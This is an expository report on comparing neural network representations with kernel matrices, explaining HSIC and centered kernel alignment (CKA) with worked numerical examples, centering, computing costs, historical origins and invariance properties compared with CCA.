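# Comparing neural network representations with kernel matrices

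## Why two models' embeddings cannot be compared input by input

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer combines a list of numbers using weights learned in training and passes a new list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. The list that a model produces at one layer for one input is the model's representation, or embedding, of that input. Each position in the list is a feature.

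Researchers compare embeddings because two networks can compute the same answers in different ways. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists studies of how representations develop during training, how extra width and depth affect them, and how supervised models differ from unsupervised ones. For such studies, researchers need a numerical measure of how similar two sets of embeddings are. Commonly, they build a table for each model showing how similar the embeddings of every pair of inputs are, then compare the two tables. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed one such method for comparing neural networks, centered kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers use these tables because comparing the embeddings directly fails even in very simple cases.

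### One row per input

Suppose two models embed the same n inputs. Stacking the first model's embeddings gives a representation matrix X with n rows, one per input, and p1 columns, one per feature. The second model's embeddings give a matrix Y with n rows and p2 columns. Row 7 of X and row 7 of Y describe the same input, but the columns of the two matrices have no such correspondence.

Many models do not produce a single vector per input, so researchers have to choose how to get one. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each, so a sentence of twenty tokens has twenty vectors at every layer. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, uses the vector that feeds the final classifier. In BERT and ALBERT, which process a whole sentence at once, this is the vector of a special class token at the start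 of the text. In SmolLM2, which processes text from left to right, it is the vector of the final token, the only one that can depend on the whole text. *ReSi* also uses the mean over all tokens.

Convolutional networks slide small filters over an image and produce a stack of grids called feature maps. A layer might have 8 by 8 positions, with 64 numbers, or channels, at each position. Flattening the stack gives one row of 4,096 numbers per image. Averaging over positions gives one row of 64 numbers per image, but loses the information about where in the image each feature appeared. Giving every position its own row turns 1,000 images into 64,000 rows of 64 numbers. Klabunde and colleagues point out that this last option works only if both models' feature maps have the same height and width, or if the researcher upsamples one of them, because X and Y need equal numbers of rows. Flattening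 avoids that constraint, but it turns position in the image into one more arbitrary column label.

### Features without a common order

Cosine similarity, the obvious measure for comparing two embeddings of one input, requires both vectors to have the same number of features. It is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, computed by multiplying them feature by feature, adding up the products, and dividing by the two vectors' lengths. If one model has 512 features and the other 768, then 256 features have no counterpart, so both the cosine and the difference between the vectors are undefined. Appending 256 zeros to the shorter vector or cutting 256 features from the longer one would make both calculations possible, but the results would depend on the arbitrary order of the features.

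The order of neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. If two neurons swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, but two columns of its representation matrix change places. Klabunde and colleagues describe two ways to equalise widths for measures that require it: padding the shorter vectors with zeros, or using principal component analysis to shorten the longer ones by keeping only the directions in which they vary most. Those measures then search for the best alignment between the two spaces, which padding alone does not provide.

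The difficulty remains even when the two layers have equal width. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) took pairs of networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights, cut both at the same layer, and fed the output of the first part of one directly into the second part of the other. They measured cross-entropy, which grows as the hybrid's predicted probabilities depart from those of the intact second network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the hybrids averaged 6.99 for a ten-layer network and 4.69 for ResNet-20, a deeper one, although the second figure varied a good deal between runs. Both averages are worse than the score of about 2.3 that a model would get by always giving each class a probability of one tenth. When the researchers inserted a trained linear map at the join,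 the ResNet-20 hybrids came close to full accuracy at most layers, and the worst of them kept 80 percent of it. The first network's activations therefore already contained most of the information the second network needed, but in different coordinates.

The output layer of a classifier is an exception. Its columns stand for the same classes in both models, so a researcher can compare outputs entry by entry. Some specially built word embeddings also have axes with fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", but the hidden layers of ordinary networks do not.

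A rotation in two dimensions shows the problem. Rotating every embedding by 90 degrees changes (x, y) to (−y, x). The dot product of the old and new vectors is −xy + xy = 0, so the cosine similarity between each input's old and new embeddings is also 0. A per-input comparison would therefore find no similarity, even though the rotation preserves every distance between inputs. In the table below, inputs a and b are √5 apart both before and after the rotation.

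| Input | Original model | Same model, rotated | A model with three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | (7, 4, 5) |
| b | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (4, −2, 5) |
| c | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−4, −4, −2) |

### Learning a map between the spaces

One remedy is to learn a translation. Linear regression looks for the matrix M that brings YM as close as possible to X, and reports the share of the variation in X that the fit recovers:

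R² = 1 − ‖X − YM‖² / ‖X‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and each column of X and Y has mean zero. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, call this kind of work "bridging" and distinguish it from measuring. Researchers can use a bridge to pool data from several brains or to put images and text into a joint space, but it is more awkward as a measure of similarity.

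Whether two layers seem similar can depend on how the map between them is fitted. Csiszárik and colleagues compared maps fitted to the activations by least squares with maps trained to make the hybrid network perform its task. The least-squares maps did markedly worse and ruined accuracy at several layers where the trained maps succeeded. Training can also settle on a poor map. This problem forced Li and colleagues, in earlier work, to confine their experiments to the shallowest layers. Csiszárik and colleagues reduced it by starting training from the least-squares solution.

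Regression can also give different scores for predicting X from Y and Y from X. Suppose Y has two uncorrelated features of equal variance, and X consists of only the first. Y predicts X perfectly, so R² is 1, but X predicts only the first feature of Y, so R² in that direction is 0.5. This asymmetry is informative for some purposes, since it shows that one representation contains the other, but it is inconvenient for anyone who wants a single number for how similar two models are.

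A worse problem arises when there are more features than inputs. Fitting one column of X means choosing p2 coefficients to satisfy n equations. If p2 is at least n and the rows of Y are linearly independent (no row is a weighted sum of the others), an exact solution exists whatever X contains. With 1,000 images and the 4,096 flattened features of the earlier example, a linear map from Y could fit a matrix of random numbers without error. Kornblith and colleagues observe that some networks, especially convolutional ones, have layers with more neurons than there are examples in the training set. Testing the map on inputs left out of the fit reveals this overfitting, and penalizing large coefficients limits it, but each adds a setting for the researcher to choose. Allowing only rotations and reflections is a stronger safeguard, because they cannot change the distances between points. Procrustes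 distance, the distance left between two representations after the best rotation of one onto the other, uses this restriction.

### Comparing relations among inputs

The other solution is to measure the similarity between every pair of inputs within each model separately, then compare those similarities across models. Kornblith and colleagues call this their "key insight", and it removes the need to match features.

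The three small models above show why this works. In the original model, the dot product of a and b is 5, that of a and c is −6, and that of b and c is −2. The dot products of a, b and c with themselves are 10, 5 and 4. The rotated model gives the same six numbers. The model with three features gives 45, −54 and −18 for the pairs, and 90, 45 and 36 for the inputs with themselves, which are all nine times the original values. Its vectors have a different number of entries from those of the other two models, so no cosine between them is defined, but the relations among its inputs are the same up to a change of scale.

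A kernel is a function that turns two embeddings into one similarity value. It must equal an inner product (a generalised dot product) in some feature space, which may have more dimensions than the original embeddings. The simplest is the linear kernel, the ordinary dot product used in the example. Another is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two vectors. It equals 1 when the vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ.

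Applying a kernel to every pair of n inputs gives an n by n kernel matrix, or Gram matrix, which is K for the first model and L for the second. The entry in row i and column j is the kernel value for inputs i and j. With 1,000 inputs, both matrices have a million entries, even if one model's embeddings have 512 numbers and the other's have 768. CKA reduces K and L to a single score after removing the effects of the mean and overall scale.

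Row i of K describes input i by its similarity to each of the n inputs. The columns of X are specific to one model, but the columns of K correspond to inputs, which both models share. Muttenthaler and colleagues remark that similarity tables like K can therefore be seen as an implicit bridge, since they map incompatible spaces into compatible ones without any fitting.

The method needs paired data, meaning that both models must process the same inputs and the rows must be in the same order. If the rows of Y are shuffled, entry (3, 8) of K and entry (3, 8) of L will generally describe different pairs of inputs, and the tables can stop agreeing even though neither model has changed. The tables cover only the n inputs in the sample, and they do not show which neuron in one model corresponds to which neuron in the other.

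### Earlier uses of similarity tables

In 1970, well before deep learning, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that the relations among mental representations resemble the relations among the things they represent. The internal representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a taste. They called this second-order isomorphism. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe how a researcher might apply it, by correlating people's judgements of how similar objects are with the degree to which those objects share features. Shimon Edelman applied the principle to vision in 1998, and Kornblith and colleagues cite his work among their inspirations.

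Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, applied the comparison of pairwise distances to artificial networks to settle a philosophical dispute. Paul Churchland had argued that nearness in a network's activation space captures similarity of meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that two such spaces could be the same only if their dimensions were the same, and that deciding when two dimensions mean the same thing raised the original problem again. Laakso and Cottrell replied that only the distances between points matter, not the dimensions. For each network they computed the distance between every pair of inputs, then correlated one network's list of distances with another's.

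Laakso and Cottrell tested this on small networks that sorted colour samples into five categories from measurements of reflected light. Among networks with 3 to 10 hidden units, all trained on the same encoding of the inputs, the distances between samples in one network correlated with those in another at 0.934 on average. Their correlation with distances in the raw input patterns was only 0.232, so the networks had not simply copied the structure of the data. Some agreement was to be expected because all the networks had learned the same five labels, which alone tends to pull samples of one colour together. But shared labels did not guarantee strong agreement, since networks trained on two quite different encodings of the colours correlated at only about 0.3 in the same experiment, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. The experiment established that the comparison works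 between networks of different widths. They published a fuller account in 2000.

Neuroscientists faced a harder version of the same problem. A brain scanner records from voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons, and no one knows which voxel corresponds to which unit of a computer model, or to which voxel in another person's brain. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed a general solution in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). For each brain region or model, they compute a table of dissimilarities between the activity patterns that different stimuli evoke, and then they compare the tables. They demonstrated the method by relating scans of two visual areas, the early visual cortex and the fusiform face area, to computational models of widely varying complexity. The method, usually shortened to RSA, became a standard tool in neuroscience, and Kornblith and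 colleagues drew on it in their work on kernel matrices for neural networks.

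## How kernel matrices, HSIC and CKA produce one score

CKA turns two sets of embeddings into one number between 0 and 1, in four steps:

1. Build the kernel matrices K and L. With the linear kernel, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.
2. Center both matrices, to remove the effect of each model's average embedding.
3. Multiply the centered matrices entry by entry and add up the n² products.
4. Divide by the overall size of the two centered matrices, to remove the effect of scale.

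The sum from step 3, divided by (n − 1)², is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Kornblith and colleagues write it as

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

The trace of a square matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries. H is the centering matrix, I − (1/n)11ᵀ, which is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries all equal 1/n. Multiplying K by H on both sides centers K.

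Step 3 can be written compactly as a trace. If A and B are symmetric matrices, the i-th diagonal entry of AB is the sum of AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ over all j, so tr(AB) is the sum of the products of all matching entries. For the centered matrices, that sum is tr(HKH·HLH). This simplifies to tr(KHLH) because centering a matrix twice has the same effect as centering it once (HH = H), and moving the first factor of a product to the end leaves its trace unchanged. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) uses these two facts to prove that centering only one of the two matrices gives the same sum.

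CKA then divides HSIC by the geometric mean of each model's HSIC with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

HSIC(K, K) is the sum of the squared entries of the centered K, again divided by (n − 1)², so that constant cancels in CKA. If every embedding in the first model doubles in length, every dot product in K becomes four times as large, and so does HSIC(K, L). HSIC(K, K) becomes sixteen times as large, but its square root becomes only four times as large, so CKA stays the same. The square root must cover both HSIC(K, K) and HSIC(L, L). If the formula is miscopied with the root over HSIC(K, K) alone, the score will change with the scale of the second model's embeddings, and a model compared with itself will generally not score 1.

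The 2025 survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, each containing the n² entries of one centered matrix. The entries of the two matrices correspond one to one, unlike the features of the two models.

### A worked example with four inputs

Suppose model A has two features and model B has three. The table gives their embeddings of four inputs. The columns headed "Row of K" and "Row of L" contain the two 4 by 4 linear kernel matrices, one row per input.

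| Input | Model A | Row of K | Model B | Row of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 2, 0, 0, −2 | (1, 1, 1) | 3, 1, −3, −1 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0, 2, −2, 0 | (1, 1, −1) | 1, 3, −1, −3 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0, −2, 2, 0 | (−1, −1, −1) | −3, −1, 3, 1 |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | −2, 0, 0, 2 | (−1, −1, 1) | −1, −3, 1, 3 |

Every feature of both models averages zero over the four inputs, so centering changes nothing. The first rows of K and L contribute (2 × 3) + (0 × 1) + (0 × −3) + (−2 × −1) = 8 to the inner product. Each of the other three pairs of rows also contributes 8, so the inner product is 32.

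Each row of K has squared entries that add up to 8, so the squared norm of K is 32. Each row of L has squared entries that add up to 9 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 20, so the squared norm of L is 80. Dividing by (n − 1)² = 9 gives HSIC(K, L) = 3.56, HSIC(K, K) = 3.56 and HSIC(L, L) = 8.89. The nines cancel in the final score:

CKA = 32 / √(32 × 80) = 32 / 50.6 = 0.632

The diagonals contribute 24 of the inner product's total of 32, because each of the four diagonal products is 2 × 3 = 6. A diagonal entry compares an input with itself, so for centered data it is never negative, and the diagonals add to the score even when the two models are unrelated. Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues introduced an earlier form of the measure in *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (2001). They noted that the diagonal receives too much weight in finite samples, but judged the effect insignificant. The effect is significant in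 an example this small. Randomly re-pairing the four inputs also gives 0.632 on average, so the score is not evidence of similarity. Debiased estimators of HSIC correct for this, and Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that the choice of estimator can greatly change the score.

### What goes wrong without centering

Multiplying X by H on the left subtracts from each feature its mean over the n inputs. For the linear kernel, HKH = (HX)(HX)ᵀ, so centering the kernel matrix gives the same result as centering the features and then taking dot products. In terms of individual entries,

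centered Kᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (mean of row i) − (mean of column j) + (mean of all entries)

The last term is there because subtracting both the row mean and the column mean removes the overall mean twice.

This formula works for any kernel. Cortes and colleagues show that centering the kernel matrix amounts to subtracting the mean vector in the kernel's feature space, even when that space has infinitely many dimensions. With an RBF kernel, subtracting the mean from the embeddings instead would have no effect, because the kernel depends only on the distances between them, which a shift doesn't change.

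The four-input example shows why centering matters. Adding 10 to the last feature of every embedding in both models leaves the distances between inputs unchanged, but the entries of K now range from 80 to 122 and those of L from 79 to 123. Both matrices now consist mostly of the same large constant, so the cosine between them rises from 0.632 to 0.980 without centering, but stays at 0.632 with it. Such offsets are common because many networks use activation functions that never produce negative numbers, which gives their features positive means.

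An ordinary correlation between the two tables would subtract one overall mean from each. In the shifted example, this mean is 100 in both tables, and subtracting it leaves a score of 0.010. This does not fully remove the offset's effect, because the offset also changed the rows by different amounts. An input whose last feature was 1 now has larger dot products with everything than an input whose last feature was −1. Subtracting row and column means removes this difference. Cortes and colleagues rejected the ordinary correlation because centering the values of a kernel does not center the features behind them.

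They also give an example in which the uncentered score is below 1 even though the kernel matches the labels perfectly. A fraction α of the data points lies at (−1, 0) with the label −1, and the rest lie at (1, 0) with the label +1. The kernel is the dot product plus 1, so it equals 2 for two points in the same cluster and 0 for two points in different clusters. The kernel built from the labels equals 1 and −1 for the same pairs. Both kernels divide the points into the same two groups, but the uncentered score is √(α² + (1 − α)²), which is 0.707 when the clusters are of equal size and 0.906 when one cluster has nine tenths of the points. The centered score is 1 for any split in which both clusters contain points.

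Cortes and colleagues tested a range of kernels on five regression and classification tasks with real data. They scored each kernel by its alignment with the labels, then correlated the scores with the kernels' accuracy. For centered scores, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.998 on all five tasks. Uncentered scores did almost as well on three tasks and somewhat worse on a fourth, with 0.86 against 0.96. On the fifth, a DNA classification task called splice, their correlation was −0.45, so choosing the kernel with the highest uncentered score would have been misleading. These experiments compared kernels with labels rather than networks with each other, but offsets cause the same problem in both cases.

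### The same score from pairs of features

For linear kernels there is a second way to calculate the inner product, which never compares two inputs at all. If the columns of X and Y have mean zero, then

Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖²

The first equality is the trace rule for symmetric matrices. The second moves the last factor, Yᵀ, to the front. The third holds because XᵀY is the transpose of YᵀX, so the expression inside the trace is a matrix multiplied by its own transpose. Each diagonal entry of this product is the sum of the squared entries in one row of the matrix, so the trace is the sum of all its squared entries.

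The identity holds because the order of addition doesn't matter. Each entry of XXᵀ is a sum over the features of X, and each entry of YYᵀ is a sum over the features of Y, so the left-hand side adds up XᵢₐXⱼₐYᵢᵦYⱼᵦ over every pair of inputs (i, j) and every pair of features (a, b). Summing over the inputs first gives, for each pair of features, (Σᵢ XᵢₐYᵢᵦ)², the squared dot product of column a of X with column b of Y.

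For centered data, that dot product is n − 1 times the sample covariance of the two features. Linear HSIC is therefore the sum of the p1 × p2 squared covariances between every feature of one model and every feature of the other. The two models can have different widths because YᵀX only requires X and Y to have the same number of rows. The features don't have to be matched beforehand because the sum covers every pairing.

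Linear CKA can then be written without any kernel matrix:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

In the four-input example, the columns of X are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The first two columns of Y are both (1, 1, −1, −1), and the third is (1, −1, −1, 1). The first column of X has a dot product of 4 with each of the first two columns of Y, and the other four pairs give 0. The squared dot products sum to 16 + 16 = 32, as before. XᵀX has two nonzero entries, both equal to 4, so its squared norm is 32. YᵀY has five nonzero entries, all equal to 4, so its squared norm is 80. The score is again 0.632.

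Model B has two copies of model A's first feature, and its third feature is the product of A's two features, which is uncorrelated with either of them. A's second feature can still be recovered by multiplying B's first and third features, but this doesn't raise the linear CKA score, which depends only on covariances. If B had only one copy of the shared feature, the score would be 16 / 32 = 0.5. The second copy increases the variance in B that comes from the shared feature, which raises the score to 0.632.

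The numerator is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only when every feature of one model is uncorrelated with every feature of the other. CKA is a cosine, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits it to at most 1, which it reaches only when one centered kernel matrix is a positive multiple of the other. Cortes and colleagues extend the lower bound to other kernels by writing any valid kernel matrix as UUᵀ for some matrix U and replacing X with U in the identity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes linear CKA as high when pairs of inputs with a high inner product in one model also have a high inner product in the other.

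### Computing cost

The two sides of the identity give the same number but require different amounts of computation and memory. Computing K and L takes about n²(p1 + p2) multiplications and requires storing 2n² entries. Computing XᵀX, YᵀY and YᵀX takes about n(p1² + p2² + p1p2) multiplications, and the storage they need does not depend on n. If both layers have p features, the second method takes fewer multiplications once n exceeds about 1.5p.

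| | Kernel side: entries | Kernel side: multiplications | Feature side: entries | Feature side: multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 inputs; 512 and 768 features | 200 million | 128 billion | 1.2 million | 12 billion |
| 1,000 inputs; 4,096 features in both | 2 million | 8 billion | 50 million | 50 billion |

The first row of the table could describe two ordinary layers run on the CIFAR-10 test set. The second could describe two convolutional layers with flattened feature maps, for which the kernel side is the better choice. The kernel side also suits an RBF kernel, because its feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

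Given the kernel matrices, CKA can be computed in time proportional to n², where n is the number of inputs. The trace of the product of two kernel matrices needs only the products of their matching entries, of which there are n². With 10,000 inputs, that takes 100 million multiplications, while multiplying the matrices in full takes a trillion. Centering also takes time proportional to n² if it uses row and column means instead of multiplication with H. *Disentangling Mean Embeddings for Better Diagnostics of Image Generators* (2024) gives the running time of CKA as proportional to n³ because of the multiplication of the kernel matrices.

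Working on the feature side saves the most computation when researchers use many inputs or calculate CKA repeatedly. In *SOTAlign*, Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) considered CKA as a training objective for bringing image and text embeddings into a common space, with batches of up to 32,000 items. A kernel matrix for a batch of that size has about a billion entries. They note that factorising the kernels makes the running time grow only linearly with the batch size. They still preferred another objective, because CKA forces the whole similarity table to match its target too closely.

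*Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) compares a network's last hidden layer, which has p features, with its c outputs, and reports that this takes about npc operations. That count covers YᵀX, but the norm of XᵀX adds about np², which is more whenever the hidden layer is wider than the output. Even so, with p around 1,000, the calculation took less than a minute on a laptop for all the experiments. Working with features directly becomes impractical for the neural tangent kernel, which compares inputs by how the output responds to changes in the weights, because it has as many features as the network has parameters.

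Memory can run out before either calculation begins, because the simplest implementation keeps the activations for the whole dataset. Thao Nguyen, Maithra Raghu and Simon Kornblith had this problem with very wide and deep networks in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020). They split the data into small batches, averaged each of the three HSIC terms over the batches, and then calculated the CKA ratio from those averages. They proved that the result converges to the value for the full dataset if the HSIC estimator is unbiased. *Disentangling Mean Embeddings* instead calculates a complete CKA score for each batch of 100 images and averages the scores. This also saves memory, but an average of ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages, so the two methods can give different scores on the same data.

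A program can also compute linear CKA exactly, one batch at a time. YᵀX is a sum over inputs, so the program can add up each batch's contribution, keep running totals of the features for centering, and discard the activations. It then stores only the three feature matrices, which is feasible for a layer with a thousand features but not for one with a million.

### Origins

Statisticians had linear CKA decades before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *A Unifying Tool for Linear Multivariate Statistical Methods*, Robert and Escoufier (1976) studied two sets of measurements on the same n individuals, with p variables in one set and q in the other. They treated each set as a configuration of n points, with one dimension per variable, and measured the similarity of the two configurations with the RV coefficient, which Escoufier had introduced in the early 1970s. Kornblith and colleagues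 note that linear CKA is equivalent to this coefficient and to Tucker's congruence coefficient of 1951.

*Tests of independence and Beyond*, a survey of such measures, calls the RV coefficient an early generalisation of correlation to groups of variables. The connection to correlation is exact when each model has one feature. If X and Y are single centered columns x and y, linear CKA equals (x·y)² / (‖x‖²‖y‖²), the square of their correlation. A correlation of 0.8 between two features therefore gives a CKA of 0.64.

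The name "alignment" comes from separate work on kernel machines, learning algorithms that use data only through a kernel. These algorithms need a suitable kernel to work well, and Cristianini and colleagues wanted a way to judge one before training. For a task with two classes, the ideal kernel equals 1 for two examples of the same class and −1 for examples of different classes. They defined alignment as the uncentered cosine between a kernel's matrix and this ideal matrix, then adjusted kernels to increase it. On a breast cancer dataset with half the examples labelled, the adjustment raised alignment on the remaining examples from 0.084 to 0.181. With only a fifth labelled, alignment on the remaining examples fell from 0.081 to 0.034, even though it rose on the labelled ones.

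Cristianini and colleagues also offered a proof that high alignment guarantees a classifier that generalises well. Cortes and colleagues later reported that this proof was wrong, and proved a corresponding result for the centered version. They aimed to learn good combinations of kernels, and described both centering and normalisation as critical to the definition. Without normalisation, their measure is HSIC up to a constant factor.

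Arthur Gretton and colleagues proposed HSIC in statistics as a test of whether two variables are independent. In *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (2005), they started from the cross-covariance operator, which extends a matrix of covariances to feature spaces that may be infinite-dimensional. The Hilbert-Schmidt norm likewise extends the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They argued that their estimate was simpler than any other kernel test of dependence and needed no user-defined regularisation.

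Kornblith and colleagues combined these lines of work in 2019. Cristianini and Cortes had mainly compared a kernel with a set of labels, but the same formula accepts any two kernel matrices for the same inputs, including matrices from two layers or two networks. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) changes the last step. It keeps the inner product but drops the division, so it measures the distance between the two centered kernel matrices instead of the angle. It divides each linear kernel matrix by the number of neurons, so that a wider layer does not count as larger just because it has more features. Doubling the length of every embedding in one model still changes this distance, but not CKA.

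## Which differences between embeddings the score ignores

Linear CKA reaches 1 only when one model's centered kernel matrix is a positive multiple of the other's. Many different embeddings share a kernel matrix, so two sets of embeddings can score 1 without being identical. After centering, they can still differ by a rotation, a reflection or a change of overall scale. This holds even if the two models have different numbers of features.

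### Why different widths do no harm

Suppose X and Y are centered and have p1 and p2 features, with p1 ≤ p2. Then XXᵀ = YYᵀ exactly when Y = XQ for some p1 by p2 matrix Q with orthonormal rows, meaning that each row has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Multiplying by Q maps the points of X into a p2-dimensional space without changing any distance or angle.

To prove one direction, suppose Y = XQ, where Q has orthonormal rows. Then QQᵀ = I, so YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

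For the other direction, let K be the kernel matrix that X and Y share, and let r be its rank. Write K = UΛUᵀ, where the r columns of U are the eigenvectors of K with nonzero eigenvalues, and the diagonal matrix Λ contains those eigenvalues. Then define

A = XᵀUΛ^(−1/2) and B = YᵀUΛ^(−1/2)

Both have orthonormal columns, because AᵀA = Λ^(−1/2)UᵀKUΛ^(−1/2) = I, and the same calculation works for B. The columns of X lie in the space that the columns of U span: if a vector w is at right angles to that space, then Kw = 0, so ‖Xᵀw‖² = wᵀKw = 0. It follows that X = UUᵀX = UΛ^(1/2)Aᵀ, and likewise Y = UΛ^(1/2)Bᵀ. The two representations now differ only in their last factor, and Q = ABᵀ turns one into the other:

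XQ = UΛ^(1/2)AᵀABᵀ = UΛ^(1/2)Bᵀ = Y

If r = p1, then A is a square orthogonal matrix and QQᵀ = ABᵀBAᵀ = AAᵀ = I, as required. If r < p1, we can add p1 − r further orthonormal columns to both A and B, which is possible for B because p2 ≥ p1. The new columns of A are orthogonal to every row of X, so XQ stays the same.

For example, among the three small models at the start of the report, the model with three features had dot products nine times those of the model with two, so its embeddings should be three times a rotated copy of the two-feature model's. The rows of Q are (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, −2/3, 2/3). Q maps input a's embedding in the two-feature model, (3, 1), to three times the first row plus the second, which is (7/3, 4/3, 5/3). Tripling this gives (7, 4, 5), the embedding of a in the three-feature model.

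Linear CKA is therefore 1 exactly when, after centering, Y = sXQ for some positive number s. Reordering the neurons, adding a constant to a feature or appending features that never vary does not change the score. An RBF kernel depends only on distances, so rotations do not affect it either. Rescaling the whole embedding leaves the kernel unchanged only if the researcher sets the bandwidth from the data, as Kornblith and colleagues did using a fraction of the median distance between inputs.

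CKA ignores some substantial differences. If a researcher flattens a convolutional layer's feature maps, scrambling the positions of the activations in the same way for every image only reorders the columns, so the score does not change. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz et al., 2021) proposed a distance for convolutional layers that changes under such scrambling but still ignores a shift of the whole image.

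Two layers can have a score of 1 without being interchangeable. Csiszárik and colleagues point out that CKA cannot serve as the objective for fitting a map between two networks. Applying any rotation after a map with the best score leaves the score unchanged, but most rotations would give the second network activations it cannot use.

### The case for ignoring every linear map

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), the leading proposal for comparing networks at the time, ignored much more than rotations. It represented each neuron as a vector with one entry per input, and each layer as the subspace that its neurons' vectors span. On this view, two layers with the same span contain the same representation. An invertible linear transformation replaces the neurons with new combinations of themselves but keeps the span, so it doesn't change the representation.

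A layer typically multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W before doing anything else. Replacing X with XA, for an invertible matrix A, and W with A⁻¹W leaves the product XW, and therefore the network's output, unchanged. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) gave this as the reason that invariance to invertible linear maps suits neural networks, in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. Csiszárik and colleagues joined two trained networks with one linear map, and their experiments give the argument some empirical support.

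Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is invariant to invertible linear transformations. It first finds a weighted sum of X's features and a weighted sum of Y's features whose correlation over the n inputs is as high as possible. It then finds the next best pair, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same model, and continues until there are p1 correlations. The usual score is their mean or the mean of their squares. An invertible linear transformation changes the weights needed to produce a given sum, but not which sums are available, so the correlations stay the same.

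Raghu and colleagues illustrated the approach with two small networks trained on the same regression task from different random starts. The most active neurons of the two networks responded quite differently across the dataset, but after alignment the leading directions were almost identical, apart from their sign. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, they kept only the 25 leading directions of a layer with 512 neurons and got nearly the original accuracy without retraining. They needed many more than 25 individual neurons to do as well, so the useful directions were spread across neurons.

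### When there are at least as many features as inputs

Kornblith and colleagues proved a theorem about any similarity measure s that does not change when an invertible linear transformation is applied to its first argument. If X and Y are both n by p matrices of rank n, with n inputs and p features, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z, so the measure cannot distinguish X from Y. A matrix can have rank n only if it has at least as many features as inputs.

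The proof constructs an invertible matrix A such that XA = Y. The n rows of X are linearly independent vectors in p dimensions, so we can add p − n rows to complete them to a basis, which gives a p by p matrix X′. Completing Y in the same way gives Y′. Both matrices are invertible, so A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible. Then X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation are XA = Y. Since applying A does not change s, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

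With centered data, the problem begins one feature earlier, at n − 1 features, because the rows of a centered matrix add up to zero and its rank is therefore at most n − 1. The same argument applies once the rank reaches that maximum. For example, with three inputs and two features, any three points that do not lie on one line form a triangle, and a linear map with a shift can turn any triangle into any other. CCA therefore gives every pair of triangles a score of 1. Linear CKA can be as low as about 0.71 for a thin triangle and an equilateral one, since no rotation turns one into the other.

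This is a practical problem for the convolutional layer described earlier, with 1,000 images and 4,096 flattened features. If the centered embeddings have full rank, CCA will give it a perfect similarity score with any other such layer, including one filled with random numbers. More inputs would help, but for the widest layers CCA would need more inputs than the training set contains, a requirement that Kornblith and colleagues considered unnatural. Researchers can also reduce the number of features first, as Morcos and colleagues did by averaging each channel over all image positions. The theorem therefore does not rule out CCA for narrow layers and large samples.

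Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, ignores even more differences, because no invertible transformation changes it, linear or not. Kornblith and colleagues rejected it for comparing networks because, in a network whose layers are all invertible, every pair of layers has the same mutual information, equal to the entropy of the input.

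### Scale affects what a network learns

The second objection from Kornblith and colleagues applies to layers of any width. When a layer's activations are transformed, changing the weights to compensate can preserve the network's output, but training proceeds differently with the transformed activations than with the originals.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear model trained by gradient descent on squared error. Each step multiplies the remaining error along the i-th principal direction of the inputs by 1 − ηλᵢ, where η is the step size and λᵢ is the variance in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features both have variance 1. With a step size of 0.5, the error along each halves at every step, and after ten steps only 0.1 percent remains. If the first feature is stretched tenfold, its variance becomes 100, and training needs a smaller step size to stay stable. With a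 step size of 0.005, the error along the stretched feature still halves at every step, but 95 percent of the error along the other feature remains after ten steps. If training stops early, the model will have learned mainly from the stretched feature.

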